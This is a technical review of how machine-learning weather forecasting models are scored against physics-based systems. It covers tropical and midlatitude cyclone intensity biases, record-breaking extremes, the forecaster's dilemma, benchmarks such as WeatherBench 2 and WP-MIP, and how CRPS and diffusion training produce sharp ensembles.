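To measure intensity, Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest 10-metre wind near the storm's track in each ensemble member and then averaged these maxima, so differences in storm position between members couldn't lower the result. At short and intermediate lead times, FGN and GenCast still had weaker peak winds than the HRES analysis. Their shortfalls were similar, even though FGN placed the storms better. The IFS ensemble's bias stayed within 10%. The learned models' bias shrank at long lead times, but by then many of the storms had died out.

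In 2025, FGN's global wind field had more small-scale energy than the HRES analysis, and GenCast's had only slightly less, so smoothing in the usual sense doesn't explain why their cyclones were too weak. Checking the models' kinetic energy spectra would not have revealed the problem.

The training data are a more likely cause. Over all storms and lead times, the peak winds and central pressures in both models resembled ERA5's more than those of the HRES analysis, even though both were later trained on HRES data. Within that weaker range, wind and pressure still varied together realistically. The later training may have been too short to replace what the networks had learned from ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the weak winds, and they had no version of either model trained without ERA5 for comparison.

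Track and intensity errors were only loosely correlated, so ensemble members with equally good tracks could have very different intensities. Across individual members of the learned ensembles in 2025, position error had a correlation of about 0.4 with wind error and just under 0.5 with central pressure error.

Even a score calculated only around cyclones can fail to show that a model's peak winds are too weak. In the 2021–23 comparison, GenCast's global CRPS was about 1% better than FourCastNet 3's. Around cyclones, its CRPS was 3 to 5% better from day one to day nine, yet it underestimated peak winds more than FourCastNet 3 for roughly the first six days. The cyclone CRPS combines seven variables over a box that encloses the storm's whole track, and the ring of strongest wind fills very little of that box.

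On the same score, FGN and GenCast improved on the IFS ensemble in 2025 by a larger percentage around cyclones than over the whole globe. This suggests that their skill does not come only from ordinary weather, at least for the position of the storm and the broad fields around it.

### Why TCBench ranks the models differently

TCBench seems to contradict these results. Gomez and colleagues scored forecasts of the 2023 cyclones up to five days ahead, and GEFS, the American numerical ensemble, had the best track CRPS. Track CRPS is the ordinary CRPS computed with distances between storm positions instead of differences between values.

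Much of the disagreement probably comes from the treatment of missing forecasts. If a model's output contained no matching storm, Gomez and colleagues filled the gap with persistence, which assumes that the storm stays where it was. After five days, persistence has an average error of about 1,700 km in the North Atlantic. For example, a model with an average error of 400 km that misses the storm in 20% of cases would score 660 km after filling, while a model with an average error of 500 km that misses it in 5% of cases would score 560 km and rank higher.

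Two results in TCBench suggest this effect is large. AIFS had the best single-forecast tracks beyond the first day, and Gomez and colleagues attribute this largely to AIFS having fewer gaps to fill. In a separate North Atlantic comparison that scored only the available forecasts, Google's cyclone model had a track CRPS of about 218 km at five days, compared with 405 km for GEFS. But the Google model had far fewer forecasts that could be scored, and those may have been the easier cases.

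Both ways of handling missing forecasts bias the comparison. Losing a real storm is a serious error, and the 2018 results suggest that learned models do this more often with weak storms. Chalumeau and colleagues' location score leaves out such failures, although they report the share of matching members separately. Filling the gaps with persistence penalises these failures, but it also penalises a model whose forecasts are missing because nobody published them or because the tracking program failed to match them.

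The benchmarks also differ in the seasons they cover and in some of the model versions. TCBench includes storms that never became hurricanes, and its winner, GEFS, wasn't in the other comparison. The 2025 results are more relevant for choosing a model to forecast the track of an established hurricane. TCBench is more informative about how reliably a model keeps a tropical system, even a weak one, in its forecast.

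The two benchmarks agree more closely on intensity. In TCBench, the uncorrected global models, both numerical and learned, did not beat a forecast of unchanged storm strength until lead times of 24 to 48 hours. GEFS did slightly better than the best uncorrected learned model.

Nearly all the models failed to predict rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which is common in the most destructive storms. Gomez and colleagues counted an ensemble as predicting it if at least 30% of its members did. By that rule, GEFS predicted 0.3% of the cases, the IFS ensemble 0.1% and GenCast 6%. The single forecasts from Pangu-Weather and AIFS predicted none. Weak inner cores are therefore a problem in global numerical models too, although averaging made the problem worse in the early learned models.

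Dedicated intensity predictors have since closed much of the gap. *AIFS-TC* (2026) describes a simple correction that makes a learned model competitive with the best operational intensity forecasts, and Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) reports state-of-the-art accuracy for both track and intensity.

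## Midlatitude storms and record-breaking weather

Learned models forecast winds that are too weak in midlatitude cyclones as well as tropical ones, so the problem is not limited to very small features. Midlatitude cyclones are the much larger low-pressure systems that bring winter gales to Europe and North America. Single-forecast models also tend to fall short on record heat and cold, although the newest learned ensembles forecast record heat better than the numerical ensemble does.

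### A winter of midlatitude cyclones

Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, compared the IFS with seven learned models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi, AIFS, the second version of FourCastNet, Aurora and FengWu. Each model made a ten-day forecast every day from October 2023 to March 2024. A tracking program found 1,008 cyclones in the IFS analysis for that period. It matched a forecast cyclone to a real one if their centres stayed within 4 degrees (about 440 km) of each other for the first day.

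The learned models predicted the cyclones' positions about as well as the IFS, and AIFS and FuXi did better between days four and eight. The IFS had almost no bias in central pressure for the first eight days, but every learned model made the cyclones too shallow. By day ten the bias was under 5 hPa in Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, AIFS and FourCastNet, and about 10 hPa in FengWu, Aurora and FuXi. The first four models had pressure errors of similar average size to the IFS's, but their errors were biased towards weak storms instead of cancelling out as the IFS's did.

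Dacre and colleagues also took the strongest 10-metre wind within 6 degrees of each centre. After six hours, the learned models' errors were already 2 to 3 m/s, mostly because their winds were too weak. The IFS had no such bias. Part of the gap is due to the finer grid of the IFS analysis, but even against ERA5, the better learned models' winds were 1 to 1.5 m/s too weak. Wind damage grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a forecast of 24 m/s for a 25 m/s wind understates the damage by about 12%.

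FuXi's wind error doubled abruptly on day five, when the model switches to a second network trained for days five to ten. This fits the earlier finding that training on longer lead times increases smoothing. The jump is much less prominent in FuXi's global RMSE.

### Storm Ciarán

Storm Ciarán struck north-western France, the Channel Islands and southern England on 2 November 2023, and at least 16 people died across northern Europe. Its central pressure had fallen by 34 hPa in 24 hours. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023) started Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two versions of FourCastNet from ECMWF's operational analysis two days before the storm's peak. They compared the results with six numerical forecasts.

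| | Central pressure at 06 UTC (hPa) | Peak 10 m wind at 00 UTC (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| IFS analysis | 954 | 34 |
| ERA5 | 954 | 30 |
| Numerical forecasts | 950–953 | 30–40 |
| Learned forecasts | 951–955 | 25–26 |

The learned models correctly predicted the pressure at the storm's centre but not the wind around it, which depends on how steeply the pressure rises away from the centre. In the real storm the steepest rise was to the south-west, where a narrow band of very strong wind followed the lines of equal pressure. None of the learned models produced that band. They also blurred the sharp front that wrapped around the storm's western side.

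Charlton-Perez and colleagues checked whether the weak winds broke the balance between wind and pressure. After smoothing out small-scale noise, they found that the learned and numerical models did not clearly differ in this balance. The fault probably lay in the shape of the pressure pattern, so a balance test alone would not have detected it.

As with tropical cyclones, the more likely cause of the shortfall is training that rewards smoothing. The grid and the training data cannot explain all of it, because ERA5 itself had a peak wind of 30 m/s and forecasts from the numerical system behind ERA5 did not have the weak bias.

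### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) looks at weather beyond the range of the training data. It defines a heat record as a temperature above every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and defines cold and wind records in the same way. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell is counted separately at each time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of records.

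Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all had a lower RMSE for wind. For record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three learned models at almost every lead time, by the widest margin in short forecasts. The same was true in 2018, and when Zhang and colleagues scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on one common set of record-breaking events.

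In two-day forecasts, the learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The further a temperature rose above the old record, the more they underpredicted it. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it tended to underpredict the largest heat and wind records only slightly. The learned models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas physical equations have no such limit.

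### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only when an extreme occurred favours forecasters who predict extremes too often. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulated quantity that has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One third of the variance is predictable and the rest is chance. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it, while the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to that forecast. The last forecaster knows nothing and always predicts 0.

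| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extremes. The highest outcomes are mostly cases in which chance raised the value in a way nobody could have predicted, so even a perfect forecast is too low for them.

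The same arithmetic affects the comparison between smooth and sharp forecasts. Suppose forecast and outcome follow a bell curve and have a correlation *r*. When the outcome is *y* standard deviations above normal, the average forecasts are

$$\text{full strength: } r\,y\qquad\qquad \text{damped for lowest RMSE: } r^2y$$

The damped and full-strength forecasts both fall short by an amount proportional to *y*, but the damped forecast's shortfall is almost twice as large when *r* is close to 1. With *r* = 0.9, damping lowers the RMSE over all cases by 3%. In cases where *y* = 4, however, the damped forecast has an RMSE of 0.86, compared with 0.59 for the full-strength forecast, although both contain the same information. Smoothing alone would therefore produce an error that grows steadily with the margin of the record, so such an error isn't proof of a cap.

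Numerical forecasts show the same effect. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that HRES had a much lower RMSE on heat records than the mean of the IFS ensemble. Neither forecast uses a neural network, but the ensemble mean is smoother.

Lerch and colleagues show that selecting cases by the forecast is safe. When a good forecaster predicts 35°C, the temperature should average 35°C, however extreme that is. For forecast distributions, another remedy is to keep every case but score only the part of the distribution above a threshold *c*:

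$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_c^\infty\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than *z*, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if the outcome *y* was no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. A false alarm now raises the score. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar remedy for single-valued forecasts.

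The dilemma affects some of the storm studies more than others. Dacre and colleagues averaged over both weak and strong cyclones, so their results would have revealed a model that exaggerated every storm. Their main result is therefore safe, but their finding that errors were larger during strong gales is less secure. Storm Ciarán was chosen for its severity, so it can't show on its own that learned models generally make storms too weak, but its results agree with those from the full winter.

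To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues added tests that count false alarms. They calculated precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. They then recalculated both after raising or lowering all of a model's forecasts by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which can compensate for forecasts that are consistently not extreme enough. HRES still had the higher precision at the same recall for heat, cold and wind.

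This is their best evidence of a real deficit. A good conditional mean is highest when a record is most likely, so smoothing alone shouldn't make it lose such a test. But the main comparison judged HRES against the HRES analysis and the learned models against ERA5, so the models weren't forecasting exactly the same records. Wessel and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies with the opposite result. In those studies, after the best possible statistical adjustment, single learned forecasts contained more information about extremes than numerical ones.

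### Training without the strongest cyclones

Failure to extrapolate differs from smoothing. If the training data contained nothing like an event, a learned model could fail to forecast it even when it is perfectly predictable from the equations.

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly by training FourCastNet with and without the strongest tropical cyclones. A "gray swan" is an event that is possible but too rare to appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that the model's cyclone forecasts were substantially better when the training data included such storms. Smoothing is unlikely to explain the difference, because leaving out storms doesn't change how the loss function rewards it. The forecaster's dilemma still applies, because a test on strong cyclones alone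 favours whichever version predicts them more often.

However, predicting a local record may not require extrapolation. A July temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Seville, and a network might apply what it learned in one place to another. Zhang and colleagues cite GraphCast's good prediction of Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall as a possible example, perhaps because similar weather patterns had produced extreme rain elsewhere. The records in their own study are local, so they mix events that are new to one place with events that are new everywhere.

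### Better results for learned models

Learned models do better on extremes within the range of past weather. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, started GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from the same analysis as HRES and compared the three models' forecasts for the hottest, coldest and windiest 5% of cases in 2020. Globally, GraphCast had a significantly lower RMSE than HRES at most lead times for all three types of extreme. Pangu-Weather was significantly better than HRES only for heat one to three days ahead.

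Olivetti and Messori acknowledge that their scores are open to the forecaster's dilemma. But selecting observed extremes should have helped HRES, the sharper model, which makes GraphCast's lead more impressive. Other choices helped GraphCast. Forecasts were scored against ERA5, which GraphCast was trained on, and the 1.5-degree comparison grid removed much of the fine detail in HRES's forecasts. The global thresholds also combined all places and seasons, so an ordinary winter day in Antarctica could count as extreme cold.

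HRES mostly did better for extreme heat in Europe, North America and East Asia, while GraphCast did better in the tropics. HRES also best reproduced the frequency of extreme values. In five-day forecasts for North America, the learned models' highest temperatures were about 2°C too low.

Ensembles allow a fairer comparison because they don't have to reduce the possible outcomes to a single value. Physics World (2026) reports that two members of Zhang's team suspect learned ensembles will have similar trouble extrapolating. Wessel and colleagues found no sign of this for heat in 2022. They compared the IFS ensemble with the operational version of GenCast and with FGN, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if not). They included every case, whether or not a record occurred.

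| Ensemble, three days ahead | Improvement over the IFS in Brier score for heat records |
|---|---|
| FGN | 24% |
| GenCast, operational | 21% |
| IFS after statistical correction | 14% |

Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the IFS ensemble predicted and 0.97 times as often as FGN predicted. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45% of the observed records were hotter than every IFS member, but only 9 to 17% were hotter than every FGN member. Statistical correction reduced the IFS figure to 9 to 16%, so most of these misses came from correctable errors in the ensemble's average and spread.

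These results depend on which dataset defines the records. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the HRES analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The main comparison used the HRES analysis, which both learned ensembles had trained on. Against ERA5, their advantage largely disappeared, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

Weather stations provide a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than the IFS's after 72 hours and 19% better after 84 hours. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times. This is good evidence that learned ensembles can forecast local heat records, but it covers one year and one variable. Temperature also varies more smoothly than wind, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the same two ensembles underestimated the peak winds of tropical cyclones.

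## What weather scorecards measure and what they leave out

Researchers compare learned weather models mainly on a few public benchmarks. Each benchmark specifies which variables are scored, how fine the comparison grid is, and which data are treated as the true weather. These choices determine whether a physical flaw can affect a model's score.

### From two variables to eight

*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020), the first widely used benchmark, was deliberately simple. It scored forecasts of Z500 and temperature at 850 hPa, three and five days ahead. It used RMSE as the main score because RMSE is easy to compute and resembles the quantity most networks are trained to reduce. It left out extremes because there was no standard way to score them.

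The researchers' own simple neural network had a five-day RMSE of 757 m²/s² for Z500, compared with 334 for the IFS and 816 for a forecast of the usual weather for that week of the year. The network's five-day maps were unrealistically smooth, and its six-hour forecasts missed a wave pattern in the tropics, which the researchers took as a hint that it hadn't captured basic physics. The benchmark had no separate score for either fault.

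In WeatherBench 2 (2023), Rasp and colleagues expanded the list to eight headline variables. Four are at upper levels: Z500, temperature and wind at 850 hPa, and humidity at 700 hPa. The others are near-surface temperature, wind speed, sea-level pressure and daily rainfall. The table compares the two benchmarks with WP-MIP, the 2026 comparison of models from eleven institutions.

| | WeatherBench | WeatherBench 2 | WP-MIP |
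|---|---|---|---|
| Test period | 2017–18 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Comparison grid | 5.625° | 1.5° | 0.25° |
| Shortest wave on that grid | 1,250 km | 333 km | 56 km |
| Reference | ERA5 | ERA5 for learned models, HRES analysis for the IFS | Analyses from five centres |

WeatherBench 2 calculates its headline scores on a grid that can't represent waves shorter than two of its cells, or 333 km, so the scores exclude all finer detail. This helps a sharp model because misplaced small features don't raise its RMSE, but the model also gets no credit for the small features it forecasts correctly.

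ECMWF uses its own scorecards mainly to compare a new version of the IFS with the one in service. The scorecards show separate results for regions such as the tropics and each hemisphere, and they include checks against direct observations as well as analyses. Rasp and colleagues point out that the scorecards are a small part of ECMWF's evaluation, which also draws on many more measures and on comments from experts and users.

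Developers often reduce a scorecard to the percentage of cells in which their model wins. A win of 0.5% then counts as much as a win of 15%. Results in neighbouring cells are also correlated, since a model that predicts Z500 well on day five will usually do so half a day later. GraphCast's 1,380 targets therefore amount to far fewer than 1,380 independent tests. The percentage also depends on which rows are included. GraphCast's share of wins rose when its developers left out the highest level.

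### A rainfall score that doesn't favour smoothing

WeatherBench 2 uses RMSE to score single forecasts of every headline variable except rainfall. Heavy rain is rare and hard to place, so RMSE strongly favours a forecast that spreads light rain over a wide area. For rainfall, the benchmark instead uses SEEPS (stable equitable error in probability space), which sorts each day into dry, light rain or heavy rain. SEEPS sets the boundary between light and heavy rain for each location so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain.

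The penalties also depend on how often a place is dry. For a place that is dry on half of all days, the formula gives these values:

| Forecast | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Light rain | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy rain | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A forecaster who always predicts light rain gets a penalty of 1 on the half of days that are dry and 3 on the one-sixth of days with heavy rain, for an average penalty of 1. Always predicting dry weather or always predicting heavy rain also averages 1, so predicting light rain every day has no advantage.

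In Rasp and colleagues' comparison, HRES had the best result on the rainfall score SEEPS, and blurrier forecasts such as the ensemble mean did worse. Using RMSE reversed the order. Because the comparison used ERA5's unreliable rainfall data as its reference, it is weak evidence about which model predicts real rain best, but it shows that changing only the score can reverse a ranking.

### Physical diagnostics in WeatherBench 2

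The WeatherBench 2 paper includes some physical diagnostics outside its headline scores. One is the energy spectrum along circles of latitude between 30° and 60°, for geopotential, humidity, wind and rainfall. The PhysMetrics.Weather paper by Kasteleyn and colleagues lists WeatherBench 2 as having no spectral measure, which is true only of the headline scores.

Maps of average error also showed that GraphCast's wind speeds were too low, increasingly so at longer lead times, although its eastward and northward wind components had no such bias. Averaging over possible outcomes can produce this combination. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the west or from the east, the mean eastward component is zero. A forecast of zero is unbiased for the component, but its wind speed is 10 m/s too low. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM didn't have the wind speed bias.

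The paper reports no test of the balance between wind and pressure, of vertical motion, or of the conservation of air and water. A model could therefore lose much of its rising air without directly affecting its WeatherBench 2 results.

### Starting states that contain later observations

Many published comparisons gave learned models a better starting state than a real forecast could have. ERA5's analysis for midnight UTC uses observations made up to 9 a.m. The operational analysis used to start HRES includes observations only up to 3 a.m., because a later cutoff would delay the forecast. A learned model that starts from ERA5 at midnight therefore benefits from six more hours of observations than HRES does.

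At 06 and 18 UTC, ERA5 also uses observations from only up to three hours ahead. Lam and colleagues compared forecasts started at these times with those started at midnight and noon to estimate the advantage, and found that GraphCast's RMSE differed by up to 5%. Rasp and colleagues nevertheless kept the midnight and noon starts, partly because some important baselines existed only for those hours.

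ERA5's 12-hour observation windows also caused a zigzag in the learned models' scores. The midnight and 6 a.m. states come from the same window, so to get from one to the other a network only has to imitate the IFS version behind ERA5. The noon state comes from the next window, so it also reflects changes made in response to new observations, which are harder to predict.

The advantage of starting from ERA5 seems modest in practice. In WeatherBench 2, versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from the operational analysis had very similar scores to those that started from ERA5. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather generally did better from the operational analysis than from ERA5 for about the first four days. But they used operational analyses as the reference, which favours a forecast that starts from one.

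### Checking a model against its own analysis

An analysis shares some of the errors of the model that helped produce it. Suppose a numerical model is half a degree too warm over a stretch of ocean with few observations. The analysis there is mostly the model's own earlier forecast, so the analysis is also too warm. Judged against that analysis, the model appears almost unbiased, while a forecast with the correct temperature appears half a degree too cold.

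WeatherBench 2 scores the IFS against its own analysis and learned models against ERA5, on which they trained, so each is compared with the dataset that favors it. If the IFS were also scored against ERA5, it would show an error at the start of the forecast because its analysis differs from ERA5. The choice of reference matters most at short lead times, but for near-surface temperature it still affects scores later in the forecast.

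Weather stations provide a more independent reference. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) argues for using them because most people want a forecast for a particular place, and *WeatherReal* (2024) provides a benchmark built from station readings. However, stations are sparse in many regions, their quality varies, and one station may not represent a whole grid cell. Scoring a forecast station by station reduces the bias towards a model's own analysis, but it doesn't test physical consistency because it leaves out the relations between places and variables.

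### WP-MIP: 122 forecasts from 2024

A working group of the World Meteorological Organization launched WP-MIP in late 2024, whose design reduces both fairness problems. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe contributions from ten numerical models, six learned models and three hybrids. Under the protocol, each model produces a ten-day forecast every three days throughout 2024, 122 in all. The three-day gap makes the forecasts nearly independent, and 2024 falls outside most of the training periods.

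The participants made one set of forecasts from their own analyses and another from ECMWF's. The project then compared both sets with analyses from five centres, giving each analysis equal weight, so no model was scored only against its own analysis.

The other numerical models had higher errors than ECMWF's model for temperature at 500 hPa when they used their own starting states. All of them improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, and the German model's RMSE became indistinguishable from that of ECMWF's model. A difference in error between two forecasting systems can therefore come entirely from their starting states.

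The Canadian, Japanese and American learned models follow GraphCast's design, and their RMSE was close to that of ECMWF's numerical model even when they started from different analyses. ECMWF's learned model had lower errors. The Canadian and American models' forecasts for days three to seven also improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis. This could mean that the models benefit from a better starting state, or that they do best with the kind of data they trained on, which came largely from ECMWF. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues propose using the German learned model to tell these explanations apart, because it trained on a different reanalysis.

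That model also differed in keeping a steady average temperature relative to the analyses. Most of the other learned models became colder as the forecast went on, possibly because ERA5 and the analyses used in their later training have slightly different temperatures. The Canadian hybrid, which follows the Canadian learned model at large scales, had the same cooling trend.

To measure smoothing, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared the strength of the winds at 250 hPa, about 10 km up, with ECMWF's analysis at each wavenumber *k*:

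$$\gamma(k)=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E_f(i,k)}{E_a(i,k)}}$$

Here *E<sub>f</sub>* is the kinetic energy in forecast *i*, *E<sub>a</sub>* is the energy in the analysis, and *N* is the number of forecasts. A value of 1 means waves of that size have a realistic strength.

On day ten, all six learned models had significantly too little energy beyond wavenumber 20, at wavelengths below about 2,000 km. In the China Meteorological Administration's model, the deficit began at wavenumber 5. According to McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, that model had the lowest temperature RMSE after day seven because it suppressed scales it couldn't predict. A forecaster who saw only the RMSE would choose it for long-range forecasts, although its weather systems were much too weak.

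The spectra also showed that the Brazilian numerical model's winds were too weak over a wide range of scales, probably because its numerical method removes too much energy. The hybrids had nearly the same energy as their numerical models, except for a small deficit around the scale where the learned guidance ends.

All six learned models were trained on squared error, and WP-MIP includes no ensembles, which would have required a coarser grid. The deficit beyond wavenumber 20 is therefore good evidence about squared-error training, which several forecasting centres still use, but not about newer ensembles trained on the CRPS.

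### Tests of whether a forecast could happen

Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, separates three properties that meteorologists call realism. A forecast has functional realism if it is close to what happened on a particular occasion, which is what RMSE measures. Forecasts have structural realism if they have the same statistics as observations, such as variance. A forecast has physical realism if it is a possible state of the atmosphere according to established science.

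Ben-Bouallègue uses the term "falsification" for testing whether a forecast is physically realistic. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should reject a theory when an observation contradicts it. Here, a meteorologist instead rejects a forecast when it contradicts established theory. A forecast of negative rainfall fails immediately. For a subtler test, the meteorologist can add a small disturbance to the starting state and check whether it spreads as physics predicts.

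A perfectly accurate forecast would have all three kinds of realism, but perfect physical realism guarantees neither of the other two. For single forecasts, accuracy and structural realism can conflict, because restoring a model's lost variance can raise its squared error. Ensemble scores such as the CRPS remove this conflict, because they improve when the forecast probabilities become more reliable. Physical realism is harder to score, and researchers still disagree about whether a single number can express it.

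### Spatial tests, forecasters' judgement and new benchmarks

McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues also plan to use spatial verification, which measures errors in a feature's position, structure and strength separately. A storm forecast 100 km too far east but otherwise correctly then has a position error of 100 km instead of a double penalty. Some of these methods need a rule for matching forecast features to real ones, and the cyclone benchmarks showed that such rules can strongly affect a ranking. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (Skok and Pic, 2026) provides artificial fronts, local events and noisy fields for examining how scores behave before anyone relies on them.

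In another planned test, working forecasters will judge WP-MIP's rainfall forecasts without being told which model made them. They may notice strange features that no existing test checks for. However, they could still recognize some learned models, because a very smooth rainfall map suggests one.

ChaosBench, a benchmark by Nathaniel and colleagues, supplements the usual scores with spectral measures, including the spectral residual that PhysMetrics.Weather later adapted. Because the residual uses logarithms, halving the energy of 400 km waves counts as much as halving that of 4,000 km waves. Kasteleyn and colleagues note that ChaosBench's only physical tests are spectral, so it can't show whether the wind is consistent with the pressure.

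ExtremeWeatherBench concentrates on the rare, damaging events that matter most to the public, but scores them with ordinary error measures. A benchmark of this kind also needs quiet days, on which a model can raise a false alarm. Otherwise it can favor models that predict extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

### The case for headline scores

Headline scores let users compare forecasts from different developers. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) describes an imaginary organisation that supplies forecasts to farmers. One group claims its model improves on climatology by 5%, and another claims 30%. The organisation lacks the information to compare the claims properly, so it chooses the second model, and the farmers receive very inaccurate forecasts. The paper recommends common baselines and tests on data that the developers didn't use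 for training.

RMSE is also hard to dispute because it requires a grid and a reference but no threshold. Effective resolution does require one, and the choice of threshold could change the ranking.

A simple target can also speed up research. In 2020, the WeatherBench network's five-day error for Z500 was more than twice that of the IFS. By the end of 2022, Pangu-Weather's error was lower than the IFS's. Larger networks and more computing power probably mattered more than the benchmark, but Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues point out in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (2026) that benchmarks let machine-learning researchers without meteorological training contribute.

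Many users need exactly what these scores measure. An electricity company that wants tomorrow's temperature in one city has little use for a realistic wind field 5 km up. Even Ben-Bouallègue accepts that physical realism is sometimes more desired than needed. The scores are less adequate for a flood forecaster, who needs the right combination of rainfall amounts across a river basin, and meeting users' needs doesn't show that a model has learned atmospheric physics. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues treat competitive headline scores as necessary but not sufficient, which fits the evidence better than dismissing the scores or relying on them alone.

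### What could happen if developers trained on physical measures

Networks learned to smooth their forecasts because developers trained them on a score that smoothing improves. Training on a physical measure could have similar side effects. For example, a network penalised for every departure from geostrophic balance could reduce the penalty by weakening the converging winds that produce rain. Setting negative rainfall to zero before publishing a forecast would let it pass a test for impossible values, but wouldn't correct the process that produced them.

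Rasp and colleagues anticipated a loophole of this kind in WeatherBench 2. In high mountains, some pressure levels lie below the ground, so the benchmark leaves those points out. They used the climatology, not each forecast, to decide which points to exclude. Otherwise, a network trained on the score could have learned to lower its pressure surfaces below the ground at difficult points so that those points no longer counted.

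In the closest existing experiment, Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast. Its cyclones became more realistic, even though the loss function has no term for them. However, the finest scales became too energetic, and short-range rainfall forecasts got worse. Training on a physical measure can therefore produce real improvements but also new faults that the measure doesn't prevent.

Using several measures together makes this kind of failure easier to detect. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) reports that its rainfall model, FitzRoy, closely matches the spectrum of radar observations, gives reliable probabilities, and predicts light and heavy rain about as often as they occur. Adding random noise could correct a model's spectrum, but it would probably make the other two results worse. Testers can also keep some measures out of training, as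 they do with some years of weather data.

*Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot* (2026) proposes training a neural network, called a critic, to score how realistic a forecast is. This could detect faults that nobody has defined in advance. However, Bröcker and colleagues want tests that meteorologists can interpret, and a critic's score may not show what is wrong with a forecast. A critic also can't detect faults that don't appear in its input data. This one used temperature, wind and pressure at or near the surface on a 1.5-degree grid, so it couldn't detect missing detail at scales below 333 km or winds aloft that don't fit the pressure.

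## Whether sharp ensemble forecasts are physically consistent

Newer learned models avoid smoothing, the most visible fault of the early models, by producing an ensemble of different forecasts instead of a single compromise. Each member can then show a storm at full strength, but its sharp detail can still be unrealistic. The evidence for physical consistency is good for motions larger than several hundred kilometres and much weaker for smaller ones.

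### How CRPS training rewards distinct members

To train an ensemble model on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), developers typically run the network twice from the same starting state with different random numbers. If the two outputs for one variable in one grid cell are *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the value that occurred is *y*, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\bigl(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\bigr)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

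The last term lowers the loss when the outputs differ. In the earlier example of a storm of depth 10 in one of two cells, a network that always outputs 5 has a loss of 5 in each cell, while one that outputs 10 half the time and 0 half the time has an average loss of 2.5. Unlike squared error, the CRPS therefore favours the sharp members.

With this version of the score, called the fair CRPS, the loss is zero whenever *x*₁ equals *y*, however far *x*₂ is from *y*. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which presents the method behind ECMWF's AIFS ENS, introduces an "almost fair" version that avoids this weakness.

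### How diffusion produces a sharp forecast

GenCast uses diffusion instead. During training, its network learns to remove random noise added to the true next state of the atmosphere, given the two preceding states. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and denoises it in stages.

In the two-cell example, the noise at first contains no information about the storm, so the best estimate is the average, a depth of 5 in each cell. But random differences in the noise make the storm slightly more likely in one cell, and each stage starts from the partly cleaned map. As the storm becomes clearer in that cell, fewer outcomes fit the map, and their average becomes sharper. The final map has one storm of depth 10, which could be in the other cell with a different sample of noise.

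Diffusion takes more computing because the network must run 39 times for each 12-hour step. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report in *GenCast* that their model still produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes and scores better than ECMWF's numerical ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

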